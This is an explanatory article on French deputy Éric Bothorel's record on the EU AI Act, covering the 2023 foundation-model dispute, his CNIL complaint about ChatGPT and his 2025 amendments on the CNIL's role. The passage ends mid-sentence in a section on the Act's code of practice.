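# Éric Bothorel's positions on the EU AI Act and generative AI regulation

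## Who Éric Bothorel is and what the EU AI Act requires

Éric Bothorel, born in Paimpol in 1966, is a member of the French National Assembly for Côtes-d'Armor, a department on the north coast of Brittany. He belongs to Renaissance, President Emmanuel Macron's party, and has specialised in digital policy since he entered the Assembly in May 2017. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it in June 2024.

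As a French national deputy, Bothorel had no vote on the Act, but he works on the French laws related to it. His best-documented positions on AI are amendments from 2025 and 2026, well after France pushed in 2023 for lighter rules on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adaptable by developers to many uses.

### Bothorel's digital record

Bothorel was a Socialist before he joined Macron in 2017, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron propose Eric Bothorel à la présidence de l'Arcep* (2026). He took over Corinne Erhel's seat, and the Assemblée nationale lists his latest re-election on 7 July 2024. He now sits as an *apparenté* (attached to a group without being a full member) of the Macronist group Ensemble pour la République, according to LCP's *Le député Eric Bothorel proposé à la tête de l'Arcep par Emmanuel Macron*. He sat on the European Affairs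 Committee in November 2018, and the Assemblée nationale (2024) listed him on the Economic Affairs Committee in October 2024. He has also co-chaired two cross-party study groups, one on cybersecurity and digital sovereignty and the other on data, knowledge and AI.

Bothorel's fullest early statement of his views on EU digital law concerns tax. Bothorel and Karamanli (2018), in *Rapport d'information sur la fiscalité du numérique*, backed a Commission plan for a 3% levy on the turnover that large platforms earn from their users' activity and data. It would have applied to firms with more than €750 million in worldwide revenue and €50 million in the EU, thresholds that Bothorel defended as a way to spare start-ups. He supported the plan even though he told the committee that a tax on turnover was unsatisfactory, because it hits firms that make no profit, and that it was illogical to leave out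 the main online retailers. If OECD talks had produced no worldwide agreement by 2020, he wanted the European tax to start automatically.

His reason was partly that an imperfect European tax would always be better than uncoordinated measures by individual states, as he told the committee. According to the conclusions he presented, multiple national solutions would fragment the single market. He described the tax as the complement to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which he thought had given Europe its own voice on digital matters. These statements predate generative AI and don't establish his view of the AI Act, but they show that he accepted a common rule he considered flawed.

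Bothorel was rapporteur (the member who steers a bill through the chamber) for the law of 1 August 2019 on access to the 5G network. Journal du Net describes the law as implicitly aimed at the Chinese manufacturer Huawei.

His best-known work is a report on public data. Prime Minister Jean Castex's office announced its delivery on 23 December 2020, after a six-month mission (Matignon, 2020). The report, *Pour une politique publique de la donnée* (Bothorel, Combes and Vedel, 2020), covers data, algorithms and source code held by the state. Bothorel wrote it with Stéphanie Combes, who ran the Health Data Hub, the national platform for health data, and Renaud Vedel, the government's national coordinator for AI. French law already made public data open by default and free of charge, with exceptions for privacy and official secrets, but the mission found that administrations did not always comply.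 Its recommendations, 37 by the count of Interoperable Europe, the European Commission's portal on digital public services, included a chief officer for data, algorithms and source code. Where data could not be open, the mission wanted administrations to share it with one another and to give researchers, innovators and entrepreneurs secure access. *Rapport Bothorel se donner les moyens des ambitions grâce au logiciel libre* (2021), by the free-software association April, praised the report for treating free software as a pillar of public policy.

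Bothorel called early on for more data to be shared, including with private innovators. That data belonged to the state, though, and the mission's case for opening it does not apply to novels or newspaper archives, whose owners may want to refuse access or charge for it.

Two other episodes in 2020 show that Bothorel did not always side with the governing majority or with civil libertarians. In April he was an early supporter of StopCovid, the state-backed contact-tracing app that worried many privacy advocates. In November he was one of ten members of Macron's group who voted against its "global security" bill, which restricted the filming of police officers, among other things. Because he broke with his group on a prominent bill, the positions of the government or the group are weak evidence of his own views.

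By autumn 2024 he was also a member of OPECST, the parliamentary office that assesses scientific and technological choices for both chambers. The office is governed by a law of 1983 and has eighteen deputies and eighteen senators. The Assemblée nationale describes its role as that of an intermediary between politics and research. OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 194* (2024) lists Bothorel among the deputies excused from the meeting of 3 October, at which the office elected its leadership after that summer's parliamentary elections. In November, OPECST published a long report on AI. Bothorel is listed in it as a member of the office, but its judgements are those of the three colleagues who wrote it.

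His time as a deputy may end soon. On 30 November 2026 the Élysée announced in *Proposition de nomination d’Eric Bothorel comme président de l’ARCEP* (2026) that Macron intends to appoint him head of Arcep, the independent regulator of telecoms, postal services and press distribution. The responsible committees of both chambers must vote first, and they can block the appointment if at least three-fifths of their combined votes cast are against it.

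### Two sets of rules in one law

*ChatGPT, et après ?*, the OPECST report by Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin (2024), describes the AI Act as two schemes placed side by side. The first, from the Commission's 2021 proposal, regulates uses of AI according to their risk. Parliament and the Council added the second during the negotiations to regulate the underlying models.

Under the first scheme, what matters is what an AI system is for. The strictest rules are outright bans. As adopted in 2024, Article 5 prohibits eight practices, among them:

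- scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment;
- scraping facial images from the internet or from security cameras, without a specific target, to build recognition databases;
- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

High-risk uses are legal but carry heavy obligations. Some involve safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. The rest are listed in an annex that covers eight areas, including recruitment, education, access to credit, policing and the courts. The company that puts such a system on the market must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs and technical documentation, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. It must also show that the system meets these requirements before selling it. Systems that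 do only a narrow or preparatory task in one of the listed areas can be exempt, but not if they profile people.

Below that level, the duties are mostly about disclosure. People must be able to tell that they are talking to a machine, and providers of generative systems must mark synthetic images, sound, video and text in a form that software can detect. The Act adds almost no requirements for most other uses, such as spam filters.

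This scheme suits products with a known purpose but fits large language models badly, because the same model can draft a poem, sort job applications or answer a patient's questions, and its developer may not know how it will be used. The Act therefore has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, roughly what negotiators had called foundation models. These are models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. Developers of the most powerful ones, those with "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce their risks, report incidents and ensure cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than a certain amount of computation, a threshold that was among the points disputed in 2023.

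### Article 53 and the opt-out

Article 53 contains the duties that apply to providers of general-purpose models at every level of power. A provider must:

1. keep technical documentation of the model, including how it was trained, tested and evaluated, and hand it to the authorities on request;
2. give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own obligations;
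3. have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for detecting and respecting rightsholders' refusals;
4. publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

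The third duty depends on an older law, the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which contains two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content. Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions may mine works to which they have lawful access for scientific research, and rightsholders cannot refuse. Under Article 4, anyone else may mine works to which they have lawful access for any purpose, including commercial ones, unless the rightsholder has opted out by expressly reserving the right. For online works, the directive gives the example of a machine-readable opt-out, such as an instruction in a website's code for crawlers to stay away. France wrote both exceptions into its intellectual property code in 2021.

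Under the two laws together, a developer can collect web pages to train a model without permission or payment, relying on the exception, unless the publisher has opted out. If the publisher has opted out, the developer needs a licence, and the policy that Article 53 requires must include a way to detect the opt-out. The AI Act's preamble extends this to any provider that sells in the EU, wherever the training took place. The Act creates no new right to payment and keeps the directive's default, which leaves it to the author to object.

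Some rightsholders deny that a 2019 mining exception was meant to cover generative AI, but the AI Act is written as though it does. Even rightsholders who accept the scheme have trouble finding out whether a developer ignored their refusal. The Act's preamble asks for a public summary that is comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, with allowance for trade secrets. For instance, a provider could list its main data collections and describe the others. Such a summary might show that a provider crawled a newspaper's site, but it will rarely show that a particular novel was in the training data. The preamble also rules out a work-by-work copyright check by the AI Office, so a dispute over one book goes to a national court, where the claimant ordinarily has to prove the copying.

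### A model is not yet a system

The AI Act treats a model as a component. The model becomes an AI system once someone adds the other parts that make it usable, such as an interface.

Suppose a software company in Rennes builds a customer-service chatbot for banks. It does no training itself and pays another firm for access to a large language model. Under Article 53, the firm that trained the model must write the documentation, maintain the copyright policy and publish the summary of the training data. The company in Rennes is the provider of a system, so it must make sure customers know they are dealing with a machine. It doesn't have to publish a training summary, because it chose none of the data.

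If a bank asks the company in Rennes for a version that also decides which customers are creditworthy, the model stays the same but the credit system is high-risk. The company then takes on duties such as risk management, logging and human oversight. It can hardly meet them without knowing how the model behaves, which is why Article 53 includes its second duty. If the company retrains the model on its own data, the preamble limits any new model-level duties to the change it made.

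A company can both develop models and provide systems built on them, as OpenAI does with its GPT models and ChatGPT. The distinction matters for policy because rules on models apply to a small number of developers, while rules on systems apply to the far larger number of companies that buy from them. Much of the argument in 2023 was about how to divide the burden between the two groups.

### What a deputy can do about an EU regulation

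A regulation applies directly in every member state. France does not have to transpose it into national law, as it would a directive, and the National Assembly cannot amend it. The government represented France in the Council while the text was being negotiated.

A deputy can try to influence that voice. The simplest way is to ask a minister a question, in writing or in the chamber, which puts the government's answer on the record but does not bind the government. More formally, Article 88-4 of the Constitution requires the government to send draft EU laws to both chambers, which can then adopt resolutions on them. Each chamber can also formally object that a draft does not respect subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot act well enough themselves. If enough other parliaments agree, the draft must be reviewed.

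Bothorel has used the resolution procedure himself. In the 2017–2018 session he and Constance Le Grip were rapporteurs for a European resolution on the digital single market. According to the Assemblée nationale report on it, they wanted the chamber to take a position in the coming debates on telecoms privacy, the free flow of non-personal data, cybersecurity and the taxation of digital firms. His 2018 tax report ended in conclusions that the European Affairs Committee adopted under the same article. The outcome suggests that these conclusions carried little weight. The Council never reached the unanimity that tax law requires, and in July 2019 France passed its own 3% digital tax, the kind of national measure the committee had warned about. Deputies in a president's camp can also talk to ministers directly, but there is seldom a record of those conversations.

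Once an EU regulation is in force, a French deputy's power is mainly over the national law around it, where an amendment can change what French authorities and courts do. Under the AI Act, member states choose the authorities that supervise AI systems, set penalty rules within the Act's limits, and decide whether their police may use real-time facial recognition in public under the Act's narrow exceptions. They may also protect workers more strictly than the Act does. But only the Commission enforces the chapter on general-purpose models, so a deputy who wants to change a model developer's legal position has to use another branch of law, such as civil evidence. One French bill does this through a presumption of use, under which a court would assume that an AI provider had used a protected work unless the provider proved otherwise. Bothorel opposed the bill in 2026.

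## 2021–2024: the dispute over foundation models and Bothorel's part in it

In autumn 2023, France led a late attempt to keep binding rules on foundation models out of the AI Act. President Macron and his digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, argued for lighter rules, as did Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the Paris start-up Mistral AI, and Cédric O, a former minister with ties to the company. Bothorel is not known to have made any statement about foundation models or Mistral in these years. His one documented step on generative AI was a complaint about ChatGPT under data protection law in April 2023, seven months before the dispute peaked.

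### A proposal older than ChatGPT

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI by use and put no duties specifically on developers of general models. The member states settled their negotiating position in late 2022, just as OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a May 2023 interview for IRIS's *Generative AI defies Regulatory Attempts*, the economist Rémi Bourgeot said that generative AI was breaking down the barriers between specialised applications and that policymakers had to rethink their segmented approach.

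Data protection authorities could act sooner because the GDPR was already in force. Italy's regulator ordered a temporary block on ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, after finding that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on such a scale. The French authority, the CNIL, had received two complaints by early April, according to The Jakarta Post's *ChatGPT faces growing scrutiny in Europe* (2023), but neither came from Bothorel.

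### Bothorel's complaint of April 2023

Bothorel's complaint followed within days. He accused ChatGPT of giving out false information about him, in breach of the GDPR, according to *Intelligence artificielle générative et création de contenu informationnel*, a French briefing on AI and the news. On 13 April the CNIL announced a review of five complaints, including his (Blocman, 2023, *ChatGPT scrutinised by data protection agencies*).

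The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and obliges whoever processes it to take reasonable steps to correct errors. This rule is hard to apply to a chatbot. Someone can correct a false date of birth in a customer file, but a language model composes each answer word by word from probabilities and may make a different error the next time. OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT might be wrong about people, places or facts. In May 2024 a task force of European data protection authorities concluded that such warnings were useful but not enough to satisfy the accuracy rule.

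Barrot took a milder position the same week. He opposed a ban on ChatGPT and preferred rules that would bring the technology into line with French principles. The contrast with Bothorel is easy to overstate, since a complaint to the CNIL is a request for the regulator to apply existing law and need not lead to a ban.

The complaint shows that Bothorel was willing to use EU law against a leading AI company without waiting for the AI Act. It reveals little about who he thought should bear the Act's duties, because OpenAI both trained the model and ran the chatbot. If he had complained about a small company that had built its chatbot on OpenAI's model, he would have had to consider which of the two was responsible for the error. A similar question divided the negotiators in November.

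Other deputies later doubted that existing law was sufficient. In a report on generative AI that the Assemblée nationale published in February 2024, Philippe Pradal and Stéphane Rambaud concluded that the GDPR and the EU's other digital laws applied only imperfectly to the technology.

### Uses or models

The European Parliament adopted its version of the Act on 14 June 2023. This version would have required every developer of a foundation model to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, check its training data, test the model and document it for companies building on it. Developers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. These duties would have applied regardless of the developer's size or the model's power.

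Industry objected within weeks. Cédric O helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 executives predicted disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks, and warned that innovative companies would leave Europe. The French government was more guarded at that stage. Barrot told deputies in June that he, the prime minister and the economy minister were seeking a *juste équilibre* (fair balance) in regulation, according to the Assemblée nationale. A Socialist deputy complained that the European process was too slow and called for a regulator to be set up quickly. Barrot replied that France had to master the technology and build a "framework of trust" around it.

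Mensch objected on principle to regulating foundation models themselves. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on 16 November, he compared a foundation model to an engine and to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, he argued, but governments ban the malware, not the language. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," he wrote, adding that nothing in the behaviour of language models justified treating them differently.

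The second argument was that a uniform duty weighs most on the newest firms, because testing and documenting a model takes roughly the same work whether the developer employs twenty people or several thousand. Mistral was founded in early 2023 and had only about twenty employees that December, according to Le Figaro (2023). But it had just raised €385 million, so the cost of documentation was unlikely to put it out of business, though its few engineers had little time to spare.

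Supporters of model-level rules answered that some flaws can be corrected only by the developer. A company that rents access to a model cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model to remove a bias. It can only filter the answers and warn its customers. If the law regulated uses alone, the burden would fall on the many European businesses that build on other firms' models, which are mostly American. French critics of their government's position therefore argued that sparing developers would hurt innovation in France, and that developers of any nationality should share responsibility from the design stage.

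As this reply shows, Mensch's comparison is weak because a programming language does nothing until somebody writes a program in it, whereas a trained model already has tendencies that its users did not choose and may not know about. ChatGPT misdescribed Bothorel without anyone having programmed it to do so, which supports the argument for duties on developers, although he is not known to have used the example that way. The cost argument is stronger, but it supports lighter duties for small developers or weaker models rather than no legal duties.

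### The Assembly's opinion of 15 November 2023

The National Assembly's European Affairs Committee considered the Act on 15 November 2023, near the end of the trilogue negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission. Constance Le Grip, a Renaissance deputy who had worked with Bothorel on the digital single market, presented a draft political opinion. Marietta Karamanli, Bothorel's co-rapporteur on digital taxation in 2018, chaired the meeting.

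The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission des affaires européennes* (2023) records that Le Grip supported regulation but not "useless constraints" on European companies. She said the rules on foundation models must not stop a European industry from emerging, and she wanted obligations to vary with company size. In her draft, she asked for a flexible framework (*cadre souple*) for European firms.

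Manuel Bompard, of the left-wing party La France insoumise, objected that this reversed the priorities. Europe needed first of all an ethical framework that protected rights, he said, and not a cut-price one. He proposed three amendments:

- to delete a paragraph that justified police use of AI under judicial control;
- to replace the "flexible framework" with the idea of support for European companies;
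- to ask the Commission to revise the GDPR's article on employment, because of the risks that AI posed to workers.

Le Grip defended her wording, explaining that "flexible" meant obligations proportionate to risk and company size, along with regulatory sandboxes, where firms can test systems under temporary exemptions. She offered to add a reference to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights but opposed Bompard's second amendment as written. Karamanli then proposed a change to it, and the committee adopted the amendment with that change. It rejected the other two amendments and adopted the opinion as a whole. The minutes don't include vote totals.

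The final text, the Assemblée nationale's *Avis politique sur le règlement établissant des règles harmonisées concernant l’intelligence artificielle* (2023), therefore omits the flexible framework. In its place, the committee insisted on supporting European companies "in compliance with" the Charter. Le Grip kept much of the substance, since the committee still favoured criteria that take account of company size and called for sandboxes. It also asked for a check that the Act is consistent with the copyright directive, and for a revision clause, because the technology might soon make the Act obsolete.

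The committee supported the progress made in the trilogues and hoped for an agreement by the end of the year. It did not ask for foundation models to be left out of the Act. Laurence Cristol, speaking for the Renaissance group, said start-ups needed regulation because they could have no legal certainty without it. Alexandre Sabatou of the far-right Rassemblement National made the strongest call for less regulation. He wanted France and the EU to stop being "obsessed" with rules and turn to investment.

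Bothorel took no part in the discussion. He is not among the sixteen members listed in the minutes as present, the three excused or the three other deputies attending. His absence is not evidence that he disagreed, particularly since Sabatou complained that members had received the draft only twenty-four hours earlier. The opinion went to the Commission and the European Parliament but did not bind them or the French government.

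### The joint paper and the December deal

Three days later the government took a harder position than the committee had. On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper, which Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* described as a U-turn. The three governments argued that the risks came from how AI systems were used, not from the technology. They wanted the Act to regulate systems and their uses, and a code of conduct to govern foundation models.

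They called this "mandatory self-regulation". Developers would publish technical sheets describing each model, its intended uses and the results of any bias studies. A European body would draw up guidelines. Developers would face no sanctions at first, and later only for repeated breaches of the code, which made the scheme much weaker than an ordinary legal duty.

The paper upset a compromise that was taking shape. Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, had proposed stricter rules only for "high-impact" models. By 27 November the talks were stuck, Agence Europe reported in *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Parliament's negotiators would accept a code only alongside basic legal obligations, such as giving the companies that used a model the technical information they needed to comply with the Act. They also wanted binding rules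 on testing and cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. The Spanish presidency answered that it would not go beyond codes of conduct.

Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, urged the three governments to stop delaying and not to give in to the industry's claims that the Act would stifle innovation. Six technology associations asked for "co-regulation" and opposed extra requirements on the use of copyrighted data for training, arguing that EU copyright law already covered such use.

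The negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023. It put legal duties on every developer of general-purpose models and set the threshold for the stricter systemic-risk tier at 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary calculations performed during training. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not belong in that tier, and the Commission can add models below the threshold or change it. The threshold is useful because a developer can estimate the figure before training is finished, but it measures the amount of computation used in training, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. The Commission expected at the time that the threshold would cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

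In practice, France got much of what it wanted. Few developers faced the heaviest duties, and the exemptions for open-source models suited Mistral, which had published its first models openly. The code also survived, as a code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply. But Parliament prevailed on the principle, since the duties behind the code are legally binding.

Macron criticised the deal three days later in Toulouse. He said Europe could decide to regulate faster and harder than its main competitors, but it would then be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. He pointed out that Britain would have no such rules on foundation models, and wanted the EU to review the Act regularly and change it if it caused Europe to lose its leading companies. Barrot said France would examine the compromise to make sure Europe could still develop its own AI.

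France nevertheless voted for the text. The member states' representatives approved it unanimously on 2 February 2024, according to the law firm Gide's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Act entered into force on 1 August (Ho-Dac, *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l’intelligence artificielle (AI Act)*, 2024).

### Cédric O, Mistral and Microsoft

Part of the controversy concerned who was making the French case. Cédric O was minister for digital affairs until May 2022. A year later he was a founding adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it. In September 2023 the government appointed him to its committee on generative AI, on which Mensch also sat. He was therefore advising the state on AI and campaigning publicly for lighter rules while he held a stake in a company that would gain from them.

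Critics called this a conflict of interest, and the centrist senator Catherine Morin-Desailly raised it with the government in December 2023. O maintained that he had followed the lobbying restrictions France's transparency authority had imposed when he left office. His double role gave Mistral an unusually direct way to make its case to the government, but it doesn't prove that the company decided French policy. Germany and Italy signed the same paper, and Macron had his own reasons to want a French competitor to OpenAI.

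Mistral's claim to stand for European independence soon became harder to defend. In January, L'Express (2024) observed that the company seemed to be moving towards a mixed approach, keeping its basic versions open and its more powerful or customised ones closed. The magazine linked this to the difficulty of recovering research costs if competitors could freely reuse the results. On 26 February, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which would invest €15 million and offer Mistral's new closed model on its cloud service.

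Members of the European Parliament who had heard Mistral described as Europe's alternative to the American giants felt misled. In the French Assembly, Mireille Clapot, a Renaissance deputy, put a question to the government about the deal in March 2024. Bothorel did not ask it, although he belonged to the same party and shared her interest in digital policy. The partnership weakened the argument that the EU should spare Mistral to protect its own sovereignty, but it did not affect Mensch's claim that the law should regulate uses.

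### French laws on the uses of AI

While the Act was under negotiation, the Assembly also debated two French laws on particular uses of AI, and Bothorel could vote on both. The law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympics allowed a trial of software that analyses security camera footage to detect events such as crowd surges or abandoned objects, but it excluded facial recognition.

The second, the law of May 2024 on securing and regulating the digital space, covered deepfakes. The criminal code already punished publishing a doctored image or recording of someone without their consent, but its definition of a "montage" left out content that AI had generated without any original material. The government explained in a reply published by the Assemblée nationale that its bill closed this gap and added a measure on sexual deepfakes. The offence applies to the person who publishes the fake and creates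 no new duty for the developer of the image generator.

Anything Bothorel said in those debates would help show how he weighed surveillance against security, or free expression against harm to individuals. It would be poor evidence of his view on foundation models, since a deputy could want strict penalties for deepfakes and still agree with Mensch that the law should not regulate models.

His party's position doesn't indicate his own either, because Renaissance was divided in November 2023. Its deputies on the European Affairs Committee endorsed the progress of the trilogues in the same week that their own government moved to reopen the most contested part of the text.

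## 2024–2026: applying the AI Act in France

After the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, France had to decide who would enforce it. Bothorel made his clearest statements on the Act during this period. In March 2025 he tried to keep AI out of a new mandate for the CNIL, the data protection authority, partly because the government had not yet chosen the Act's French enforcers. He withdrew the two amendments he had tabled alone because the rapporteur promised to back similar ones he had co-signed, and these passed. He has made no known statement on the code of practice for model developers or on France's attempts to have the Act revised.

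### Choosing the French authorities

The Commission supervises general-purpose models, but national authorities supervise most AI systems. By 2 August 2025, each member state had to name at least one market surveillance authority, which can demand a company's documentation, order a system off the market and impose fines. Each state also had to name a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify some high-risk systems before sale.

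The Act requires each state to choose its data protection authority, or another body that meets the same conditions of independence, to oversee systems used in policing, border control and the courts. The EDPB (2024), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, wanted governments to consider them for most of the other listed high-risk uses too.

France missed the deadline. On 9 September 2025 two directorates of the economy ministry, the DGCCRF (consumer protection and fraud) and the DGE (business), put forward a draft. DGCCRF and DGE (2025) divided the listed high-risk uses by sector, for example:

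- the CNIL for biometrics, education, recruitment, policing and border control;
- the DGCCRF for vocational training;
- the ACPR, the banking and insurance supervisor, for financial services provided by financial institutions;
- the CNIL and Arcom, the media regulator, for systems that affect democratic processes;
- the Conseil d'État, the Cour de cassation and the Cour des comptes for systems that judicial authorities use.

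The draft named seventeen authorities, according to *EU AI Act Implementation*, a review of France's progress. The CNIL had the most types of use, with fifteen, ahead of the DGCCRF with fourteen and Arcom with seven. The economy ministry would coordinate the authorities, and two technical bodies, including the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, would support them.

Under this arrangement, a bank or a maker of medical devices would deal with a regulator it already knows, but seventeen authorities may interpret the same regulation differently. The draft also had no legal force. More than five months after the deadline, *EU AI Act Implementation* still counted France among the states that had not formally designated their authorities.

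### Bothorel's amendments on the CNIL

Bothorel raised the question of the authorities six months before the draft appeared, during debate on a bill to simplify economic life. Article 23 of the bill, which the government had filed in April 2024, would have required the CNIL to consider innovation in all its work. In October the Senate added a specific task of supporting AI innovation, and confidentiality for documents that companies give the CNIL when seeking its advice.

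In *Amendement n° CS748* (2025), dated 20 March, Bothorel proposed deleting the article's first eight paragraphs. He cited an unfavourable opinion from the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser. The government was also still deciding which authorities would apply the AI Act, so he thought it premature to write any policy direction on the subject into the bill.

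His fallback, *Amendement n° CS966* (2025), was narrower. It would have restored the government's original wording by keeping the general instruction on innovation and removing the Senate's additions on AI, including the words "notably in matters of algorithms and artificial intelligence". Bothorel repeated the argument about timing but did not mention the Conseil d'État.

That omission makes sense, because the Conseil d'État had examined the bill before the Senate added anything about AI. Sandrine Nosbé, a deputy from La France insoumise, told the committee that the Conseil had found no justification for the general clause in the government's impact study and had proposed dropping it. The opinion therefore supported CS748, which removed the clause, but not a fallback that kept it.

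The special committee on the bill took up the amendments on 26 March 2025. According to the Assemblée nationale, Bothorel presented CS748 briefly, giving much the same reasons as in writing. Stéphane Travert, the rapporteur, asked him to withdraw it and promised to support two amendments by Jean Terlier, another deputy in Bothorel's group, that would remove the references to AI. Bothorel had co-signed both. He withdrew CS748 and then CS966, and the committee adopted Terlier's amendments. The withdrawals therefore don't indicate a change of mind. He gave up on deleting the general clause but got the change he had sought as a fallback.

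The fullest explanation is in one of the pair, Terlier and Bothorel (2025), *Amendement n° CS224*. They argued that:

1. the AI Act already divides responsibility among several national authorities and partly defines the role of data protection authorities;
2. France would need a separate law or regulation to settle the rest, so the Senate had acted too early;
3. the addition was redundant, since the CNIL would already have to consider innovation in general;
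4. singling out AI could breach technological neutrality, the principle that the law should not favour one technology over others;
5. the Senate had not defined "respectful innovation" in AI, which would create legal uncertainty.

Bothorel had also been the first signatory of *Amendement n° CS560* (2025), which used the same reasoning. He tabled it with Travert and withdrew it before the debate.

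The argument about timing is weaker than it looks. A duty to help AI companies comply with data protection law does not make the CNIL an enforcer of the AI Act, so Parliament could have created that duty without deciding whether the CNIL would enforce the Act. Waiting for the government also meant waiting well past August. The objection to undefined terms is stronger, because a company or a court would have had to guess what kind of innovation the CNIL was supposed to support.

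The Assembly passed the bill on 17 June 2025. On 20 January 2026, deputies and senators met to agree a common text. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission mixte paritaire* (Naegelen, Travert and colleagues, 2026) records that Travert welcomed the two chambers' "perfect convergence" on Article 23. He did not discuss its wording, so his remark doesn't establish whether AI stayed out. Parliament adopted the final text in April.

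On 21 May the Constitutional Council struck down 25 articles. It objected to measures added during debate that had no link to the original bill, according to Guimbretiere's statement for the CFDT trade union, *Une censure du Conseil constitutionnel qui rappelle l’exigence de dialogue démocratique* (2026). The general clause on innovation was in the original bill, so it probably survived. The remaining articles became Law 2026-403 of 26 May 2026 (AP-HP, *Loi n° 2026-403 du 26 mai 2026*, 2026).

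### Should a data protection authority promote innovation?

Travert defended the general clause, arguing that new uses of data can conflict with the GDPR, so clear direction would help the CNIL's board. He also thought companies would consult the CNIL more readily if the law protected the documents they handed over. Sébastien Huyghe, who had served for years as a CNIL commissioner, said critics sometimes accused it of ignoring economic reality in its decisions.

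Charles Alloncle, of the right-wing UDR group, wanted to go further. In *Amendement n° CS1167*, Alloncle and Michoux (2025) proposed that the CNIL should "prioritise" innovation over its other roles, arguing that its zeal for sanctions held companies back. The committee rejected this, then debated a second amendment by Alloncle, which would have made sanctions proportionate to a company's means. The minister, Laurent Marcangeli, opposed it, noting that the CNIL had taken only 331 corrective measures in 2024 after handling 17,000 complaints. Alloncle, whose own company the CNIL had sanctioned, answered that sanctions were few but usually very heavy, and could reach half of a firm's annual profit. The committee rejected that amendment too.

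Opponents on the left wanted no innovation mandate at all. In an Assemblée nationale amendment, deputies from La France insoumise called the article "useless at best, harmful at worst". Nosbé pointed out that the CNIL already answered about 1,600 requests for advice a year. She also objected that confidentiality for companies' documents would weaken the public's right of access to administrative records. For the Greens, Bonnet, Belluco and colleagues (2025) argued in *Amendement n° 2229 (Rect)* that the CNIL's job was to study how innovation affects people's rights and freedoms, not to promote innovation.

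The clause's effect would depend largely on whether it required the CNIL to "take into account" innovation or to promote AI. Under the first wording, the CNIL could still rule against a company whenever the GDPR required it, and French law could not change that, because the GDPR is an EU regulation. The clause would mostly affect matters where the CNIL has discretion, such as the guidance it writes and the cases it pursues first. A duty to promote AI would be riskier, particularly if the CNIL also became the main supervisor of high-risk systems. It might then advise a company on a recruitment tool and later have to decide whether to order the same tool off the market.

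### A CNIL closer to business

Bothorel and Travert tabled *Amendement n° CS517* (2025), which would require the CNIL to consult the sectors concerned before issuing guidelines or recommendations. They argued that the CNIL sometimes made compliance difficult because it had not considered how a market worked. Travert said the CNIL itself wanted the change. Claire Lejeune, of La France insoumise, feared that the amendment would blur the line between the public interest and the interests of the market, but the committee adopted it.

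The committee also adopted a proposal by Terlier and Bothorel to reserve the five seats for qualified experts on the CNIL's board for people from private companies, despite opposition from Travert and the minister. Travert objected that it would end the current members' terms early, contrary to EU law, and replace computer scientists, a doctor and legal scholars. Terlier and Bothorel then proposed softer versions to the full Assembly. *Amendement n° 423* (Terlier and Bothorel, 2025) would reserve only three seats for people from private companies. *Amendement n° 421* (Terlier and Bothorel, 2025) would require five members with recognised experience of processing personal data, at least three of them working in the private sector.

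Other proposals would strengthen the CNIL or make it more accountable. *Amendement n° CS519* (2025), by Bothorel and Travert, would require the CNIL to present its annual report to Parliament as well as to the president and the prime minister. Bothorel also backed raising the penalties that companies with more than €50 million in worldwide turnover can face under the CNIL's simplified procedure. The committee adopted both.

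Bothorel commented most directly on the AI Act in *Amendement n° CS520* (2025), which failed. He listed the Act alongside the EU's laws on digital services, digital markets and data governance, and argued that so many new rules called for a "unified interpretation". He wanted the CNIL to pass any case that touched another digital regulator's field to that regulator, which would have two months to comment. This could have slowed the CNIL down, but it addressed a weakness of the seventeen-authority plan. The proposal fits his preference in 2018 for common European rules over separate national ones. He did not call for loosening the Act in any of these amendments.

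### The code of practice

For general-purpose models, the Act relies on a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission, which published it on 10 July 2025. The code turns loosely defined duties in the Act into concrete commitments. Article 53, for example, requires a copyright policy but does not specify its contents.

It has three chapters. The first, on transparency, includes a standard form for documenting a model. The second, on copyright, has developers promise not to bypass paywalls or ignore machine-readable opt-outs when they collect web pages, to reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works, and to give rightsholders a contact for complaints. They need not list the works they used in training. The third applies only to models with systemic risk, whose developers must set out in advance which levels of risk they will accept, test for dangers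 such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and report serious incidents.

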